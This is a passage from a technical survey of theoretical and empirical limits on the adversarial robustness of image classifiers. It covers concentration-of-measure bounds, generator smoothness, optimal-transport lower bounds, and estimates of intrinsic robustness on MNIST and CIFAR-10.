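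The theorem's bound can fail when images are not uniform over the whole cube. One example uses a classifier that calls an image "dark" if its average brightness is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise. If images are uniform over the cube, their median distance to the boundary is 0.19, close to the theorem's upper limit of 0.27. If instead the coordinates of dark images are uniform between 0 and 0.5, and those of bright images between 0.5 and 1, the average brightness of nearly every image is about 0.25 from the threshold. The distance to the boundary is then about $0.25 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 13.9$. The classifier and the dimension are the same in both cases, but the typical distance is about 70 times larger in the second because the data are more concentrated.

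Real images are much more concentrated than the uniform distribution, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If they lie on a surface of lower dimension inside the cube, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the surface some thickness and makes $U$ finite. But $U$ can still be so large that the theorem gives no useful distance.

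Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recount a partial converse that Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume is exponentially small in $n$. This condition is not sufficient, because two highly concentrated classes can still lie next to each other.

A classifier can also avoid the theorem by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, so that the labelled regions are small. An adversary could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful without causing a wrong label.

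### Why the l-infinity version is weak

No coordinate changes by more than the l2 length of the whole change, so the cube bound also holds for l-infinity distance. But a distance of 1, which is small in l2 for an image with 3072 dimensions, is large enough in l-infinity to replace the image with any other. Experiments commonly limit l-infinity changes to $8/255 \approx 0.031$. At that limit, for two classes with $U = 2$, the exact form of the bound guarantees an adversarial example or an error for only 6 percent of inputs.

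Two simple classifiers show why no better bound can hold for all classifiers. The first compares a single coordinate with 0.5, and the second is the average-brightness classifier. The table gives the median distance to each classifier's decision boundary for images drawn uniformly from the 3072-dimensional cube.

| Classifier | Median l2 distance | Median l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
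| Average brightness above 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.0035 |
| Largest value the theorem permits | 0.27 | 0.27 |

If a classifier uses only one coordinate, an adversary gains nothing by changing the others. The theorem covers such classifiers, so its l-infinity bound cannot be much smaller than 0.25. The bound is not very informative about classifiers that combine many coordinates, as image networks do.

Many classes strengthen the guarantee somewhat, because each label then covers a small part of the cube and the other labels cover most of it. With 1,000 classes of equal volume, each spread evenly over its own region, the guarantee at 0.031 rises from 6 to about 23 percent.

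Shafahi and colleagues also considered an adversary who may change only a few coordinates but can set them to any value. With $k$ changes, the adversary is guaranteed to succeed on at least a fraction $1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n}$ of inputs. For $U = 2$ and $n = 3072$, changing 136 coordinates (4.4 percent) is enough for 99 percent of inputs.

### Images from a smooth generator

Another way to describe concentrated data is with an image generator, a function $g$ that turns a vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, the latent vector, into an image. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the data come from a smooth generator. In the simplest version of this assumption, moving the latent vector by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$.

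They then applied the Gaussian inequality to the latent vectors. A classifier of images also divides the latent space into regions, since each $z$ gets the label of the image $g(z)$. For a given label, take the set of all latent vectors with other labels and expand it by $\eta/L$. The expansion reaches some vectors that do have the given label, and each of these has a differently labelled vector within $\eta/L$. By smoothness, the two images are at most $\eta$ apart. Adding up over $K$ equally common labels, with $a = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/K)$, gives

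$$P(\text{label changes within } \eta) \;\geq\; K\left[\Phi\!\left(a + \frac{\eta}{L}\right) - \Phi(a)\right].$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 95 percent for two labels and 99.5 percent for ten. As with the cube theorem, the result holds even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

Whether $2L$ is a small change depends on how long the image vectors are. Suppose the images are scaled so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, a change of length $2L$ is then about a fifth of an average image's length for $d = 100$ and a fiftieth for $d = 10{,}000$.

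The smoothness assumption restricts the data as strongly as the density assumption does for the cube. The outputs of a continuous generator form one connected set, so it cannot produce two classes with a gap between them. Fawzi and colleagues relaxed the assumption to allow jumps. In their version, the image may move by up to $\omega(t)$ when the latent vector moves by $t$, and $\omega(t)$ need not approach zero as $t$ does. However, large jumps also make the bound on image distance large.

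The bound is exact when the smoothness condition holds with equality and the classifier's boundary is a single hyperplane through the centre of the latent space, though the corresponding boundary between images may be highly curved. The distances are much shorter when the classifier divides the latent space into many pieces. If two labels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard with side 1, then for $d = 100$ more than 99 percent of latent vectors lie within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4 percent for a hyperplane.

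The perturbed image in this theorem is itself an output of the generator. An adversary who may use any image needs a change no larger than this, but any classifier can be modified so that the change needed is at least half as large as the one restricted to generated images was for the original classifier. The modified classifier finds the generated image closest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for that image. Suppose a change of length $r$ to a generated image fools the modified classifier. The generated image closest to the perturbed input is at most $r$ from it, since the unperturbed image is itself generated and lies at that distance. The closest image is therefore within $2r$ of the unperturbed one, and the original classifier labels the two differently.

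The theorem also extends to pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, and neither assigns any one label to much more than half of them, then the lower bound on the probability that a single perturbation of an input fools both is only $2\delta$ below the bound for one classifier. This may help to explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The theorem also covers generators that only approximate the data. The bound on the mean distance then increases by the smallest average distance that the generator's outputs must move to match the real data distribution.

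### How close real classifiers come to the generator bound

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with $d = 100$ on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured how far they had to move generated images, or their latent vectors, to change a network's label. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the inputs changed labels, as a percentage of the average length of an image or latent vector. Each range covers three networks.

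| Data and type of change | Upper bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, change in the latent vector | 1.6% | 0.61–0.66% |
| SVHN, to another generated image | 36% | 3.1–3.3% |
| SVHN, to any image | 36% | 0.39–1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, change in the latent vector | 1.6% | 0.25–0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, to another generated image | 10% | 0.48–0.83% |
| CIFAR-10, to any image | 10% | 0.02–0.20% |

In the latent space, the SVHN networks' measured distances are within a factor of three of the bound. The isoperimetric inequality is the only source of slack there, so it accounts for much of these networks' vulnerability to latent changes. For ordinary changes to CIFAR-10 images, the bound is 50 times the measured distance for an adversarially trained network and about 500 times for the least robust one. Part of this gap probably comes from $\omega$, which is set by the generator's steepest change and can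 greatly overstate the change at typical images. The rest is how much the networks could improve, but the experiment cannot separate the two parts.

The theorem also applies to human vision if we treat a person as a function from images to labels. Fawzi and his co-authors concluded that if people can resist all small changes to natural images, then no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe those images. Their generators with $d = 100$ don't contradict human robustness, because perturbations as large as the resulting bounds would be visible.

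### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument used for the sphere, the cube and the Gaussian works for any distribution and distance for which the concentration function $\alpha(b)$ can be bounded. This function is the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set of probability at least one half. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\alpha(b) = \Phi(-b/\sigma)$.

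Suppose the error set $E$ has probability $\mu$, and choose $b_1$ so that $\alpha(b_1) < \mu$. Then more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of $E$. If this were false, the set $S$ of inputs further than $b_1$ from $E$ would have probability at least one half. The expansion of $S$ by $b_1$ would then leave out at most $\alpha(b_1)$ of the probability. Since this is less than $\mu$, the expansion would include part of $E$. Some error would therefore lie within $b_1$ of a point in $S$, which contradicts the definition of $S$.

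Since $E_{b_1}$ covers more than half of the inputs, the definition of $\alpha$ applies to it directly, so expanding it by a further $b_2$ covers all but $\alpha(b_2)$ of the inputs. With the exact Gaussian function and $\mu = 1\%$, the two steps that cover 99 percent of inputs add up to $4.65\sigma$, as in the Gaussian bound. For most distributions we know only an upper estimate of $\alpha$, which gives longer distances. For example, the estimate $\alpha(b) \leq e^{-b^2/2\sigma^2}$ gives $6.07\sigma$.

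Mathematicians have such estimates for many spaces. In a normal Lévy family, a sequence of spaces of growing dimension $n$, there are constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ with $\alpha(b) \leq k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$. Distances are usually scaled so that two random points are about 1 apart. Half of the inputs then lie within about $\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu)/(k_2 n)}$ of an error, and this distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a fixed error rate $\mu$. Known examples include the sphere, the cube, the Gaussian, the rotations of $n$-dimensional space and the orderings of $n$ objects.

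Another example is any distribution with independent coordinates, where the distance counts how many coordinates differ. Talagrand's inequality for this case gives $P(E_b) \geq 1 - e^{-b^2/n}/\mu$. With $n = 3072$ and an error rate of 1 percent, an adversary can turn 99 percent of inputs into errors by changing at most 169 coordinates, whatever the distribution of each coordinate. This result does not apply to photographs, because their pixels are far from independent.

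Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reaches further distributions through Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far probability has to move. Let $W(\nu, P)$ be the root-mean-square distance in the cheapest way of turning a distribution $\nu$ into $P$. The inequality requires that, for some constant $c$,

$$W(\nu, P) \leq \sqrt{2c\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu, P)}$$

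for every $\nu$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If we restrict $P$ to a set of probability $q$, the divergence of the result from $P$ is $\ln(1/q)$.

A classical argument by Marton turns this into a statement about distance. Let $s$ be the probability of the inputs further than $\epsilon$ from $E$. Moving the restriction of $P$ to these inputs onto the restriction of $P$ to $E$ costs at least $\epsilon$, but going through $P$ itself costs at most the sum of two terms:

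$$\epsilon \leq \sqrt{2c\ln(1/s)} + \sqrt{2c\ln(1/\mu)}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is large, $s$ must therefore be small. A Gaussian satisfies the inequality with $c = \sigma^2$ in every dimension, and for $\mu = s = 1\%$ we again get $6.07\sigma$. Dohmatob concluded that for a rich set of distributions no classifier can withstand perturbations comparable to the natural noise in the data. Like the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, this result assumes that the classifier already makes some errors.

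### Is high dimension to blame?

Many of these bounds become stronger, relative to the size of a typical input, as $n$ grows, but this does not imply that large images are harder to classify robustly than small ones. Shafahi and colleagues constructed a counterexample from MNIST, the standard set of $28 \times 28$ pixel images of handwritten digits, by replacing every pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by $b^2$ without adding information.

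They proved that the best achievable l2 distance on the enlarged images is exactly $b$ times the best distance on the originals. A classifier for enlarged images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small images. Averaging shrinks a perturbation's l2 norm by a factor of at least $b$, so the combined classifier resists perturbations $b$ times as large. Conversely, a classifier for small images can enlarge its input and pass it to a classifier for enlarged images, so the gain cannot exceed $b$. The images' l2 norms also grow by a factor of $b$, so the relative robustness stays the same. In the cube bound, the growth in $U$ cancels the effect of the increased dimension.

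Networks trained on clean enlarged digits were far more vulnerable than networks trained on the originals. After adversarial training, however, the distances to the decision boundary roughly doubled when the images grew from $28 \times 28$ to $56 \times 56$, and again when they grew to $112 \times 112$, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers.

Shafahi and his co-authors also compared $56 \times 56$ digits, which have 3136 numbers per image, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3072. Networks trained on the photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The dimensions are nearly equal, so something else must cause the difference. They attributed it at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which would mean a lower $U$, but they did not measure $U$.

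Repeating pixels is an artificial way to raise the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large images to $64$, $128$, $256$ and $400$ pixels per side. They used three datasets: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (pictures from 10 image generators, where the task is to name the generator). For each dataset, they trained four network architectures at every resolution. Each architecture had an ordinary version, an adversarially trained version, and two versions that first cleaned up the input, one by JPEG compression and the other by denoising, for a total of 192 networks.

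They attacked each network with PGD and recorded $\gamma$, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolution. The last column gives the corresponding l2 distance, $\sqrt{n\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values in an image (12,288 at the lowest resolution and 480,000 at the highest).

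| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Factor | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food-30 | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.6 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | $7.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 23 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Larger images needed a smaller change per pixel in all three datasets. For the largest ResynthDB images, the typical change was less than half a brightness step on a scale of 0 to 255. But the l2 distance increased with image size, so whether robustness falls with dimension depends on how distance is measured.

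The mean squared change would have stayed constant if the best networks had scaled like the best classifiers for enlarged digits. It would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the l2 distance had stayed constant, as it does for classes with a fixed $U$. The factors for all three datasets lie between these extremes.

Bounds for all classifiers can hardly explain the decline, because the block-averaging argument also works for photographs. A classifier for $256 \times 256$ images can average blocks of $4 \times 4$ pixels and use a $64 \times 64$ classifier on the result. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the best classifier for large images is at least as robust per pixel as the best for small images, apart from small differences in how the images were shrunk. The networks in the study did worse than this, so the decline seems to come from how they learn, perhaps because they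 use fine detail that only large images contain.

The density assumption also fails for these data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the volume of each class shrinks at least exponentially with $n$, which makes the cube bound vacuous at the distances they measured. They did not determine whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend.

They also extended the cube theorem to attacks that aim for a particular label. If every label covers at least a fraction $V_0$ of the cube, forcing a chosen label takes at most about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ of extra l2 distance, which is 0.86 for $V_0 = 0.1$ in any dimension. In their experiments at 400 pixels, reaching a chosen label took 1.5 to 2 times the l2 distance needed to reach an arbitrary wrong one. The theorem cannot account for this small difference because it relies on the same density assumption.

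### Classifiers that make no errors

Bounds that start from the error rate don't apply to a classifier with no errors, but an adversary can still fool such a classifier if the classes lie close together. If an image from class 1 and an image from class 2 are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, an adversary who can move each by up to $\epsilon$ can move both to their midpoint. Any classifier gives the midpoint a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two images.

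Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into a bound for whole distributions. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and a share $m$ of each can be paired with the other using only pairs at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Then every classifier has an error rate of at least $m/2$ under attack. Finding the largest possible $m$ is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the cost of a pair is 0 if its members are at most $2\epsilon$ apart and 1 otherwise.

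As a small example, suppose three images of class 1 lie at 0, 2 and 6 on a line, and three of class 2 lie at 1, 3.5 and 10. All six points are different, so a classifier can label them all correctly when there is no attack. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, two images of different classes can be paired if they are at most 1.2 apart. The image at 1 can be paired with 0 or 2, but not both, so $m = 1/3$ and the error rate under attack is at least $1/6$. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, we can pair 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.5, and the minimum error rate rises to $1/3$.

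Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), using 2,000 training images from each class and l2 perturbations. They compared it with networks adversarially trained to distinguish two classes. For larger perturbations, the networks made more errors than the bound requires. The bound therefore allows more robust classifiers on these images, but it does not prove that anyone could train one that also works on new images.

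Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, generalised the result to other kinds of attack and derived formulas that do not require computing a pairing. One formula uses only the distance $D$ between the centres of the two classes and a function $\alpha(t)$ that limits the share of each class further than $t$ from its centre. Every classifier then has an error rate under attack of at least

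$$\frac12 - \alpha\!\left(\frac{\epsilon - D}{2}\right).$$

The proof pairs images from the classes arbitrarily. If two paired images are more than $\epsilon$ apart, at least one of them is further than $(\epsilon - D)/2$ from the centre of its class, and few images are that far away.

A second formula uses the Wasserstein distance $W_p$ between the two classes, which is the $p$-th root of the smallest possible average $p$-th power of the distance moved when turning one class into the other. The error rate under attack is at least $\frac12\left(1 - (W_p/\epsilon)^p\right)$.

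We can test both on a case with a known answer. Let the classes be Gaussians in 3072 dimensions with standard deviation 0.1 and centres 1 apart. A hyperplane halfway between them misclassifies three inputs in ten million. An adversary can shift every input by $\epsilon$ towards the other class, which leaves the centres $1 - 2\epsilon$ apart. No classifier can then have an error rate below $\Phi(-(0.5 - \epsilon)/0.1)$ under this attack. This bound is 2.3 percent for $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 50 percent, the same as guessing, for $\epsilon = 0.5$.

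The formula based on centres is very weak here. Typical images are 5.54 from their own centre, so it gives a positive error rate only when $\epsilon$ exceeds about $1 + 2 \times 5.54 = 12.1$. The Wasserstein formula is much stronger. Shifting one class by 1 turns it into the other, so $W_p = 1$ for every $p$, and a large $p$ gives an error rate near 50 percent for any $\epsilon$ above 1. This threshold is within a factor of two of the correct value.

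Estimating such bounds from real data is harder. A few thousand images in thousands of dimensions lie far apart even when the distributions they were drawn from overlap, so the sample contains fewer close pairs than the full distribution. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate typically grows exponentially with the dimension. A low bound for a sample is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists for the distribution.

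With more than two classes, an adversary can sometimes move images from several classes to the same point, where a classifier can be right about only one. The number of possible groups of classes grows quickly with the number of classes. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found they could leave out the larger groups without harm, which made the computation feasible for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are all bounds on the error rate, but most networks are trained on cross-entropy, which also depends on the network's confidence. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to such losses.

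## Do real image datasets meet the conditions of these theorems?

The argument from the error rate works for any distribution, provided we know how fast sets expand under it. Nobody has a formula for that rate for the distribution of photographs, so several groups have tried to measure it from samples.

They measure a slightly more general concentration function than the one above. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs. For a minimum error rate $\mu$ and a distance $\epsilon$, define

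$$h(\mu, \epsilon) = \inf\,\{P(E_\epsilon) : P(E) \geq \mu\}.$$

The function $h(\mu,\epsilon)$ is the least probability that the $\epsilon$-expansion of a set can have if the set has probability at least $\mu$. The earlier function $\alpha(b)$ is $1 - h(1/2, b)$. For a Gaussian, $h(\mu,\epsilon) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma)$.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, defined intrinsic robustness as the highest adversarial robustness that any classifier with an error rate of at least $\mu$ could reach. It equals $1 - h(\mu, \epsilon)$. No such classifier can exceed this value, because its error set has probability at least $\mu$ and every input in the expansion of that set is vulnerable. A classifier reaches it by being wrong inside the slowest-expanding set and right everywhere else. With Gaussian inputs, an error rate of 5 percent and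 $\epsilon = \sigma/2$, intrinsic robustness is 87 percent. Building the classifier that attains it requires knowing the true labels, so training is not guaranteed to find one.

### Why a sample is not enough

One way to estimate $h$ is to collect many images and search a restricted collection of sets for the one whose expansion contains the fewest of them. Without the restriction, the estimate can be useless, because $E$ could consist of exactly 1 percent of the sampled images. If no other sampled image lies within $\epsilon$ of those, the expansion also contains 1 percent of the sample, whatever the distribution.

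The estimate can be badly wrong, as it is on the 500-dimensional unit sphere. Random points there lie so far apart that expanding a set of 100 out of 10,000 by 0.5 reaches none of the other sampled points, which gives an estimated robustness of 99 percent. But the 100 points have no area. By Lévy's inequality, if a set covers 1 percent of the sphere's area, its expansion by 0.5 covers practically all of the sphere, so the true robustness is close to zero.

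The remedy is to search only a family of simple shapes. If the family is simple enough and the sample is large enough, the share of the sample inside each shape is close to its true probability for all the shapes at once. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate of $h$ for the family is then accurate too, as long as the expanded shapes are also simple. This second condition is not known to hold for sets defined by a neural network. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets, the results were much worse on new images than on the images used for the search.

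### Searching with boxes and balls

They took $E$ to be everything outside a union of $T$ axis-aligned boxes for l-infinity distance, and a union of $T$ balls for l2 distance. Either family can approximate any reasonable set if $T$ is large. They proved that, under mild conditions on the distribution, the best value within the family converges to the true $h$ with probability 1 as $T$ grows, provided the sample contains at least $T^4$ images.

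This guarantee applies in the limit of large samples, and real datasets are far from that limit. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to $8/255$, the best results came from 40 boxes. The theorem's sample size for 40 boxes is 2.56 million images, but CIFAR-10 has 60,000. The guarantee also assumes that we can find the best set in the family, which is a hard combinatorial problem, so the experiments used a heuristic search.

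The search with boxes aims to keep the error region away from places where images are dense, since expanding it there would take in many images. It ranks the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keeps the fraction $q$ with the shortest distances. It then groups these images into $T$ clusters, covers the clusters with boxes, and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. Expanding this region by $\epsilon$ moves every wall of every box inwards by $\epsilon$, and the images outside the shrunken boxes count as vulnerable. The search adjusts $q$ to find the most robust region that still contains a share $\mu$ of the images. The l2 search adds balls one at a time, centring each on a training image and choosing it so that its expansion takes in as few additional images as possible.

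Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the regions they found with robust networks of the time, setting $\mu$ close to each network's error rate. The first and last rows show networks that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially.

| Dataset and largest change | Network's errors, clean and under attack | Best region found, before and after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
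| MNIST, l2 1.5 | 1.00%, 20.00% | 1.08%, 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's error rate was 24 percentage points higher than the region requires, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure could not be the only reason for its vulnerability. On MNIST with l-infinity changes, the gap was so small that they thought the network was close to its intrinsic limit, but a better search later contradicted this.

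### Half-spaces expand more slowly

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single half-space. They first extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to Gaussians that are wider in some directions than in others, and to l-infinity and similar distances. Their theorem gives the slowest-expanding set exactly in two cases. For l2 distance, it is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most. For l-infinity distance and independent coordinates of equal variance, it is a half-space defined by a single coordinate.

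Half-spaces also make the computation easier. The distance from an image to a half-space has the same simple formula as for flat boundaries in the two-dimensional example, and expanding a half-space gives another half-space. If the half-space is $w \cdot x + b \leq 0$, its l-infinity expansion contains the images with $w \cdot x + b \leq \epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a given $w$, we can choose $b$ so that the half-space holds a share $\mu$ of the images. A good $w$ is one along which the images are widely spread relative to $\|w\|_1$. To find candidates, Prescott and colleagues computed the principal components of the images, the directions of greatest variation, and also tried raising the components' entries to various powers.

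The half-space method was tested on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the true value of $h$ is known. For $\mu = 0.5$ and an l-infinity distance of 1, the true value is 84.13 percent and the half-space estimate was 84.18 percent. The boxes gave no usable estimate because every region they produced expanded to cover the whole sample. For $\mu = 0.05$ at the same distance, the true value is 25.95 percent, the half-space estimate was 26.4 percent, and the box estimate was 89.8 percent.

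On images, too, the half-spaces expanded much more slowly. The table gives the share of held-out images in the expanded region. Before expansion, each region had to contain at least 1 percent of the images for MNIST and at least 5 percent for the other datasets.

| Dataset and l-infinity distance | Boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
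| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of $8/255$, the estimate of intrinsic robustness rose from about 82 percent to 93.7 percent. An error rate of 5 percent limits robustness to 95 percent by itself, so concentration lowers the limit by only 1.3 percentage points. For MNIST with perturbations of 0.3, the intrinsic limit is above 98 percent, and Mądry and colleagues' network, at 89.3 percent, was more than 8 percentage points below it.

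A simple calculation makes the l-infinity numbers less surprising. Suppose one pixel's brightness is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25. The images in which this pixel is among the darkest 5 percent form a half-space, and expanding it by $8/255$ raises the share of images it contains to only 6.4 percent. Any dataset with one widely varying pixel therefore has high intrinsic robustness to small l-infinity changes, even though no trained network makes all its mistakes on images where that pixel is dark.

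The l2 results are more informative about the structure of photographs. Using five balls, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 5.14 to 5.83 percent of CIFAR-10 images when expanded by 0.49. If pixels were independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.25, the same expansion would make every region of that size grow to at least 63 percent. A Gaussian would need a standard deviation of about 8 in some direction to allow growth as slow as they measured. Photographs can vary this much because their pixels vary together. For example, increasing every pixel value by 0.14 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 7.8. The sphere and the cube don't vary this much in any direction, which is why typical points there are close to every sizeable set.

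### Which way the estimates err

Prescott and colleagues divided the error of any such estimate into three parts. The family may not contain the slowest-expanding set, the search may not find the best member of the family, and the sample may not represent the distribution. The first two can only make the estimate of $h$ too high, which makes the estimate of intrinsic robustness too low.

The third part can make a region look more or less robust than it is, but on the images used for the search it usually makes the region look more robust. With 75 boxes on CIFAR-10 and changes of up to $16/255$, the expanded region held 19.8 percent of the training images but 28.8 percent of the held-out ones. Measuring the chosen region on held-out images, as both groups did, removes this bias and leaves only sampling noise.

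These methods can therefore rule out concentration in a dataset but not establish it. A single slowly expanding region proves that the intrinsic limit is high, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggested reading their values as estimated lower bounds on the adversarial error of existing classifiers. That reading would be correct only if they had found the best sets, and the half-space results show that they had not.

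Nearly all of this evidence comes from small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted in 2026 that earlier studies estimated the concentration function on low-resolution datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and did not measure how it changes when the same images get larger.

### Errors on ambiguous images

The concentration function ignores the labels, so shuffling them would leave $h$ unchanged even though the classification task would become hopeless. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argued that ignoring the labels makes the limit unrealistically high, because the slowest-expanding sets are in places where no sensible classifier makes mistakes.

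They illustrated the problem with two Gaussian classes of equal size, where the true label depends on which centre is closer. The slowest-expanding set is a half-space at the end of one class farthest from the other, where inputs are easiest to classify. If the centres are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, such a half-space containing 5 percent of the inputs grows to 11 percent when expanded by 0.5. A more typical classifier might have its boundary slightly in the wrong place. If the boundary is off by 0.21, the errors form a strip beside the true boundary that also contains 5 percent of the inputs but grows to 29 percent when expanded by the same distance.

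To find out where real errors fall, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how a number of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Let $\eta_y$ be the share of people who chose label $y$, and let $c$ be the official label. The label uncertainty of an image is

$$1 - \eta_c + \max_{y \neq c} \eta_y.$$

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. An image officially labelled "cat" that 60 percent of people call a cat and 30 percent call a dog scores 0.7. More than 80 percent of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2 percent score above 0.7.

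The mean uncertainty over all test images is below 0.1. For the images that the leading robust networks misclassify, it is between 0.17 and 0.23, regardless of the training method. As the networks became more accurate during training, the mean uncertainty of the images they still misclassified rose, which suggests that they learn the clear images first.

Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for slowly expanding regions, but accepted only regions whose average label uncertainty was at least 0.17. For l-infinity changes of $8/255$ and an error rate of about 8 percent, the estimated limit fell from 90 to 82 percent. The best network at the time, which also had a clean error rate of about 8 percent, reached 66 percent. The label uncertainty requirement accounts for about a third of the gap between that network and the limit estimated without labels.

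At an error rate of about 5 percent, the refinement matters less for small changes than for large ones:

| Largest change to a CIFAR-10 image | Limit without labels | Limit with label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| l-infinity 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| l-infinity 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| l2 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| l2 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| l2 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

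There are reasons to think the real limits are higher than the lower figures, which Zhang and Evans presented as the most robustness possible. They searched unions of cubes and balls with a greedy method, which has the same bias as the earlier searches. Even without labels, they found a limit of only 87.9 percent at $16/255$, although at least 92.7 percent was already known to be possible from half-spaces. The condition on average uncertainty is also fairly easy to meet. A region in which one image in twelve is mislabelled and the rest are perfectly clear has an average uncertainty of about 0.17. The 0.17 figure also reflects the networks of 2021, and a future network could make errors of a different kind.

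Ambiguous images affect measured robustness only slightly. When Zhang and Evans let one adversarially trained classifier abstain on the 2 percent of images with uncertainty above 0.7, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5 to 60.4 percent. Abstaining on 2 percent of the images could have raised it to 60.7 percent at most. The method also needs many human labels per image, which few datasets have. Zhang and Evans tried substituting a standard automatic method for finding label errors, but its results matched the human judgements poorly.

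*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives a much lower limit from the Bayes error, the error rate that no classifier can avoid because some inputs could belong to more than one class. The estimated Bayes error is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under attack, the unavoidable error rises to between 25.0 and 32.7 percent, for l-infinity changes of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and $2/255$ on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy could then be at most 67 to 75 percent. The network above probably exceeds this limit. It withstood attacks of $8/255$ on 66 percent of CIFAR-10 images, so its robustness at $2/255$ must be between 66 and 92 percent.

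### What a robust classifier requires of the data

The estimates so far assume that the classifier makes errors, whereas the cube theorem assumes that each class has a bounded density. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They thought natural images must have some property that the impossibility theorems exclude, because people recognise photographs correctly despite small changes.

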